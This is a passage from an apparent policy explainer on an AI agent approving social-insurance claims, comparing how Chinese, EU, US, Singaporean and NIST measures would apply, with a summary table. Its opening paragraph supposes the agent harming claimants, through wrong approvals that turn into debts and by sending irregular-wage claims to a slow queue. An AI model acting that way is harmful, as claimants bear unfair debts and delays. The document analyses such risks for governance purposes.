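An agent's approvals are still decisions about people, even if an office regards the agent as low-risk because it can't refuse claims. Wrong approvals can become debts when the office later asks for its money back. The agent can also disadvantage people by passing their cases on, for example if it approves claims from people with steady wages in a day but sends most claims from people with irregular wages to a queue that takes six weeks.

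In China, the Opinions encourage the use of agents for social insurance and for assisting with administrative approvals, which is close to this example. "Assisting" may mean that an official still has to decide. CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*, a translation of Chinese rules on the use of AI models in government, adds that lower-level offices should use the same systems as the offices above them. A county would then not have to choose an agent by itself, but one faulty agent could make the same mistake in every county of a province.

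The table is written as if the office were in a place where each measure applies. The NIST row is written as if the office followed NIST's advice on identity.

| Measure | What it would mean for this agent | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance | Advises against it, since claim files are sensitive. If the office goes ahead, a person should approve high-impact payments | Voluntary |
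| Singapore's framework | Allows it if the office limits the risks and sets points for human approval | Voluntary |
| NIST's initiative | Takes no position on the use. The agent should have its own identity and short-lived, narrow credentials | Voluntary |
| China's Opinions | Encourage similar uses. Regulators may require filing and testing, and may order a recall | No direct duty on the supplier until regulators act |
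| EU AI Act | Treats it as high-risk, with logs, human oversight and a rights assessment | These duties start on 2 December 2027. The GDPR applies already |
| US executive order | Requires nothing of the office. The government may have tested the model before release | Voluntary for the model's developer |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Could make the model's developer liable if an unintended action harms a claimant, provided she counts as a third party | Not law |
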